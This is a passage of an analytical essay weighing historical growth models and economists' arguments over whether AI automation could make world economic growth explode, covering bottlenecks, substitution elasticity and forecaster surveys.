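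Garfinkel's best argument for a one-off change doesn't rely on ancient statistics. Britain produced far more than its share of the key inventions of the Industrial Revolution, while China, with about 30 times as many people and a similar level of development, made very little technological progress. This would be very strange if the number of minds were the main cause of progress. He adds that institutions alone can make an enormous difference, since South Korea's economy has for much of its history grown perhaps ten times as fast as North Korea's. Energy also limited how much anyone could make or move before coal, because nearly all of it came from plants, as food, fodder or firewood.

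A defender of the loop can reply that a larger world population also means more societies trying different institutions, and that chance decides which of them starts growing quickly first. That is possible, but the loop then explains much less about when and where growth sped up. It seems more likely that population mattered and something else changed as well.

Christiano and Garfinkel are closer than this suggests. Christiano concludes only "maybe, maybe not" from history, though he considers that a big change from assuming that the future will resemble the recent past. Garfinkel leans toward a one-off change, but without much confidence. He says that if history were a series of jumps, one natural extrapolation from the two so far would make at least one more jump more likely than not.

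### Growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), Robin Hanson had already tried to work out what a history of jumps in the growth rate would imply. He treats history as a series of growth modes, each with its own constant growth rate. His preferred model has three modes.

| Mode | Time for output to double | When it became the largest part of the economy | Doublings of world output it added |
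|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | more than 9.2 |

Each growth mode grew well over a hundred times as fast as the one before. If the next does the same, output will double every one to three weeks. Hanson's estimates of when it might begin range widely. Two of the dates, 1976 and 1996, had already passed when he wrote, and most of the others fall between 2067 and 2120.

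The model fits Hanson's data much better than a single accelerating curve does, with an average error of 1.7% compared with 10%. But Roodman objects that it has no mechanism. Taken literally, it implies that the seeds of every economic revolution were already present two million years ago and took different lengths of time to become visible.

The prediction in the last row of the table can now be checked. The model puts the economy halfway between farming and industry by around 2020, which implies growth of about 5.5% a year. Actual growth was closer to 3%. Roodman's curve implied 6.5% in 2019, so two models based on opposite views of history both predicted growth about twice as fast as it was.

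In *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky's best guess is that the past fits continuous acceleration, though ambiguously. If growth instead came in a series of modes, he thinks a good extrapolation would still show a good chance of explosive growth this century, and he cites Hanson's extrapolation. He admits there is no strong reason to expect modes to follow a regular pattern. But he thinks either view of history is enough to answer people who reject transformative AI because it would break a pattern of constant growth, though the answer would be somewhat weaker with modes.

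Growth rates have changed enormously at least once, and probably twice, so Karnofsky is right that we shouldn't assume the present rate is fixed. His claim about this century is much harder to support, because two transitions are very little evidence.

Hanson's table has two transitions in about 26 doublings of output. If transitions happen at random at that average rate per doubling, and growth continues at 3% a year, there is a 22% chance of another transition by 2100, because output will double about three more times by then. But two events are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and a standard 95% range for it gives a chance of 3% to 59%. If transitions instead happen at a constant average rate per year, two in two million years gives a chance of less than 0.01%.

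Doublings do seem the better measure, because a larger economy has more people who might stumble on a faster way to grow. But this reasoning is a looser version of the feedback loop. If the modes view depends for its timing on the theory it was meant to replace, it provides little independent support for an explosion this century.

Another transition would not have to be explosive, either. Hanson also fitted a second model, which matched the same data almost as well. In that model, the next mode's doubling time could be as short as 18 days or as long as four years. A four-year doubling time means growth of about 19% a year, which would transform the world economy but is well short of 30%.

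## Whether AI could make growth explode

Growth stopped accelerating when extra output no longer led to a larger population. AI could restart the acceleration if it let an economy use extra output to build more workers and researchers.

### Copying workers

Karnofsky's *The Duplicator* explains the idea with a machine from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* that instantly copies anyone who steps into it. Each copy costs something to make, so a richer economy can afford more copies, which restarts the old feedback loop.

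Karnofsky's example starts with 100 people producing 100 units of output a year. Every 10 units produce one more copy of a person, and 100 people have enough ideas in a year to raise productivity by 5%. If ideas increase in proportion to people, output grows by 15.5% in the first year, 33% in the ninth and 97% in the fourteenth. When he made the population grow at a constant rate instead, his spreadsheet ran for about 1,000 years without trouble.

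Tom Davidson's *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021) applies the same reasoning to AI. Better ideas would lead to better chips, more efficient software and more money to spend on both. The economy could then run more AI systems, which would produce more ideas. This would require AI to replace people in most jobs, including scientific research, starting businesses and running factories.

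Economists often describe production with the equation

Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

where *Y* is output, *A* is technology, *K* is capital such as machines and buildings, *L* is labor, and α is about a third. Today companies can build more capital but not more people. If they double *K* while *L* stays the same, output rises by only about 26%. Davidson's example is laptops: the first billion help a great deal, but after ten billion the next billion hardly matter, because there is nobody left to use them.

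If AI can do the work, companies can build *L* the same way they build *K*. Doubling both doubles output, so output becomes proportional to *A* × *K*. Suppose investment expands the stock of machines and AI workers by 10% a year. If technology doubles, the same stock produces twice as much to reinvest, so the stock grows by 20% a year (ignoring wear and tear). Each advance in technology therefore raises the growth rate itself.

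### How strong the loop has to be

New ideas get harder to find, which weakens the loop. Erdil and Besiroglu's *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023) uses an estimate for the American economy which implies that doubling research effort eventually improves technology by only about 25%. That is still enough for growth to accelerate if doubling all the machines and AI workers doubles output, because the better technology then brings output to 2.5 times its original level. By their calculation, growth accelerates as long as doubling the machines and AI workers would raise output by more than about 60% without new technology.

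Shortages of things that nobody can build, such as land, could push the figure below 60%. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that the sunlight reaching the Earth is about 1,000 times human energy use and that cities cover only about 1.5% of habitable land. They conclude that output could grow at least a hundredfold before energy or land ran out. This is far below Karnofsky's ceiling of 10⁷⁰, but it would allow 30% annual growth for more than 17 years.

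Growth could explode for a while without better technology if AI workers were cheap enough. In a simple model, Erdil and Besiroglu find that 30% growth requires an AI worker to cost less than $150,000 × *s*^(10/7), where *s* is the share of output that the economy invests. Their best guess in 2023, based on how much computation a human brain does, was $15,000 per worker. At that price, investing 20% of output is enough. If the brain does ten times as much computation as they assumed, the price is $150,000 and the economy would have to invest everything it produced. Computing keeps getting cheaper, which helps their case, but the estimate leaves out the cost of robot bodies. The calculation shows little more than that an explosion is possible at plausible prices.

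Davidson gives explosive growth by 2100 a probability of at least 10%, with an unstable central estimate of about 25%. He gets the 10% by multiplying a chance of more than 30% that human-level AI arrives in time by a chance of more than a third that growth then explodes. He considers a slowdown more likely, with a chance of about 40% that growth falls until the world economy doubles only every 50 years or so.

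### What the reviewers said

Benjamin Jones, one of several economists who reviewed the report, thought 30% growth "very unlikely". Davidson had argued that growth might rise tenfold again, as it once did from 0.3% to 3%. Jones answered that the tenfold ratio depends on the ancient growth rate, which is poorly known. If growth was once 0.03%, it has risen a hundredfold, and the same reasoning would make 300% growth plausible. History clearly shows only that growth can rise by about three percentage points.

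Davidson accepted part of this, but imagined an economist in 1600 using the same argument to rule out 3% growth. This is a good answer to anyone who dismisses explosive growth out of hand, but it isn't a reason to expect it.

Jones also pointed out that 30 percent growth for about 25 years would make people roughly 1,000 times richer. Companies would have to scrap and replace most of their equipment again and again, while the owners of the old equipment and the workers trained to use it lobbied governments to stop them. Davidson replied that much of the growth could come without new infrastructure. Average income was about $10,000 a year, so giving everyone the lifestyle of people who now spend $1 million a year would be a hundredfold increase. Jones was unconvinced because most poor countries already fail to use existing technology, often because of corruption, conflict or weak property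 rights, and he saw no account of how AI would fix those problems.

Another reviewer put the chance of explosive growth in output close to zero, even if AI could do every job. People who got richer that quickly might work less, and they would also change what they buy. Suppose productivity grows by 50% a year in making refrigerators and by 10% a year in everything else. People need only so many refrigerators, so they spend a shrinking share of their money on them, and overall productivity growth falls toward 10%. The reviewer conceded that health may be an exception, since people will probably always want more of it. Much of the case for an explosion in output may depend on whether there are enough such exceptions.

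Jones thought the main obstacle to explosive growth was bottlenecks. As people get better at producing something, it gets cheaper and makes up less of the economy, which comes to consist of whatever is still hard to produce. In 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one machine, but farming has shrunk from about half of the American economy to a couple of percent. Jones also gave the example of self-driving cars, which replace drivers but don't get anyone across town faster, and more of them would only add to the traffic. Research has bottlenecks too, because even a brilliant theorist may have to wait years for a new particle accelerator.

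He also wrote in 2021 that machine learning was nowhere near taking over general cognitive work. That claim looks much less plausible now, but his argument about bottlenecks doesn't depend on it.

### How much a bottleneck allows

Suppose that producing anything requires every task in the economy in fixed proportions, and that AI makes 90% of the tasks free. If the displaced workers can all retrain for the other 10%, those tasks will have ten times as many workers. Output will rise tenfold and then stop rising, however much better AI becomes at the tasks it has taken over. If this takes 20 years, output will grow about 12% a year. Growth would be explosive only if the change took less than nine years.

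Real economies are more flexible than this. If legal research became free, a law firm could do much more of it and need somewhat less of its partners' time. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. σ is 0 when tasks must be done in fixed proportions, and no task is essential when σ is 1 or above. The table shows what happens when 90% of equally important tasks become free.

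| σ | Output if displaced workers can't do the remaining tasks | Output if they all can | Yearly growth over 20 years if they all can |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | 10 times | 12% |
| 0.3 | 2.7 times | 27 times | 18% |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 100 times | 26% |
| 0.67 | 100 times | 1,000 times | 41% |

This explains how economists can disagree so widely while using nearly the same model. Jones told Davidson that making half of all tasks infinitely productive would raise income by only 50%, and Davidson answered that it would quadruple output. Both figures assume workers stay in their current tasks, so the difference comes entirely from σ. Jones's figure implies a σ of about 0.37, while Davidson used two-thirds.

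Erdil and Besiroglu prefer the hundredfold case. They cite estimates of σ between 0.45 and 0.87, but these measure how easily companies substitute capital for labor, not how easily one task substitutes for another. When wages rise, companies automate more tasks, which makes capital and labor look more interchangeable than the tasks are. The right value for tasks is therefore probably lower. Their calculation also assumes unlimited AI labor on the automated tasks, but they estimate that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could have run at most 100 million simulated workers.

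Matt Clancy, an economist, and Besiroglu debated whether AI could make growth explode in *The Great Inflection*, a 2023 magazine piece. Clancy asked why a century of automation had not already sped growth up. In his model, machines take over 1% of research tasks each year, which leaves more people for the rest, but each remaining task also takes 1% more hours as ideas get harder to find. The two effects cancel out, and growth stays at 2%. For growth to speed up, AI would have to automate tasks much faster than in the past, or automate all of them.

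Tamay Besiroglu agreed, and expected that to happen. He argued that older machines each took over a small piece of production and required expensive changes everywhere else, whereas AI that can do whatever a person can do could take over many tasks at once. He added that bottlenecks attract investment, because automating the last expensive tasks pays best. Clancy replied that this had also been true throughout the 20th century, and growth had stayed the same.

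Magnus Vinding, a philosopher, makes a related argument against a growth explosion. World growth peaked in the 1960s and has since slowed, despite an enormous increase in computing power, and some important technologies are close to their physical limits. Slower population growth explains much of the slowdown, so the slowdown is weak evidence against explosive growth in an economy that can build its workers. The failure of computers to speed up growth is harder to explain away.

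### Weak links

Charles Jones, who has written on this subject with Benjamin Jones, also starts from computers in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). A desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as one did in the 1970s, but its user isn't 100 million times more productive, because someone still has to decide what to calculate. He calls such tasks "weak links". He thinks AI may well speed up growth, but that the large gains will come only after it has automated the vast majority of these weak links.

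Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, 87% of the productivity growth since then would not have happened. The weakest part of the study is its data on which tasks machines took over and when. Jones and Tonetti got these data by asking ChatGPT, and they call the measurement "heroic".

They set σ at 0.3. If AI did all the cognitive work that now accounts for a third of GDP, and did it infinitely well, output would rise by 18%, assuming the displaced workers added nothing elsewhere. If they could all move into the remaining work and do it equally well, the gain would be nearly 80%. The actual gain would presumably be somewhere in between, since an accountant can't become an electrician overnight. Even an 80% gain, spread over 20 years, would add only about 3% a year to growth.

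Jones and Tonetti then simulate two futures. If automation continues as it has in American business generally, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines improve everywhere as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite around 2060, unless people must always do some of the tasks. But this faster simulation starts with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the actual American rate.

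In the slow version, growth is almost the same for 75 years whether AI will eventually automate every task or 3% of tasks will always need a person. After that, growth explodes if every task can be automated and falls toward 0.5% a year if not. GDP data might therefore not settle the question for decades.

Others think the researchers have assumed that automation will be slow. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Charles Jones, predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040 because AI will automate work sooner than Jones allows for. The research group Epoch AI has built its own model of the transition, and Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that growth surges in it more easily than they expected. But one critic noticed that the model treats everything people consume as a single good. It therefore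 leaves out the skeptics' main concern, that spending will shift toward whatever AI can't improve.

### What forecasters expect

In 2021, Karnofsky estimated that transformative AI had a more than 10% chance of arriving by 2036, about a 50% chance by 2060 and about a two-thirds chance by 2100. Davidson's 25% is much lower partly because the AI would have to arrive early enough and growth would also have to reach 30%.

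Erdil and Besiroglu think widespread automation followed by explosive growth is about as likely as not by 2100. In their debate, Besiroglu and Clancy estimated the chance of explosive growth *if* AI could do most or all human tasks, where "explosive" meant at least ten times the past century's growth rate for at least a decade. Besiroglu put it at 65%. Clancy, the more skeptical of the two, had thought hard about bottlenecks and still put it at 10–20%.

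Respondents to the newest large survey expected much smaller effects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 leading economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The median respondent in each group expected American growth of 2.5% a year, compared with the 2% that government and private forecasters typically assume for the medium run. In a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses human performance on many cognitive and physical tasks, experts expected growth of around 4%.

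That is double the usual rate and far below 30%. But the models that predict an explosion do so only if AI does nearly all tasks, not just "many". The survey is good evidence that economists expect no explosion soon, but much weaker evidence about what they would expect from full automation.

Forecasts of when AI will be able to do everything have been changing. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2025, Ege Erdil and Besiroglu said they expected explosive growth, but they expected the decisive advances in AI to come in 2045 or later and didn't find a sudden explosion in AI's own intelligence plausible. In another debate hosted by Dwarkesh Patel, in November 2026, Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

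### Faster research and ordinary growth

There is now some evidence, at least at one company, for the part of the loop in which ideas lead to better AI and better AI leads to more ideas. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research.

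This needn't show up in GDP yet. AI research is a small part of the economy, and faster progress there affects other industries only once they use the results. Jones and Tonetti calculate that even if all software became free, American GDP would rise by only about 2% (with σ at 0.5), because software makes up about 2% of it. Adoption also takes time. Britain and America took from about 1880 to 1950 to electrify their factories and homes. And if tasks depend on each other, most of the gain comes only when AI removes the last bottlenecks.

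All this makes the theory hard to test, since its supporters can explain decades of slow growth. In 2021 the economist William Nordhaus suggested looking for earlier signs, such as accelerating productivity and a rising share of income going to the owners of capital, and found most of them missing. In the figures that Jones and Tonetti use, capital's share rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023. It would have to keep rising toward 100% under full automation, but it can also rise for reasons unrelated to AI.

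The two sides do disagree about the next 15 years. *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a Conversable Economist blog post by the managing editor of the journal that published Charles Jones's essay, implies that American growth in 2040 should still be within about a percentage point of 2%, even if AI is astonishing by then. Bayesian Investor expects 30% or more. Growth of 8% or 10% would prove both wrong, and it is roughly what the table gives for a world in which AI takes 25 years to make 90% of tasks free and people must still do the last 10%.
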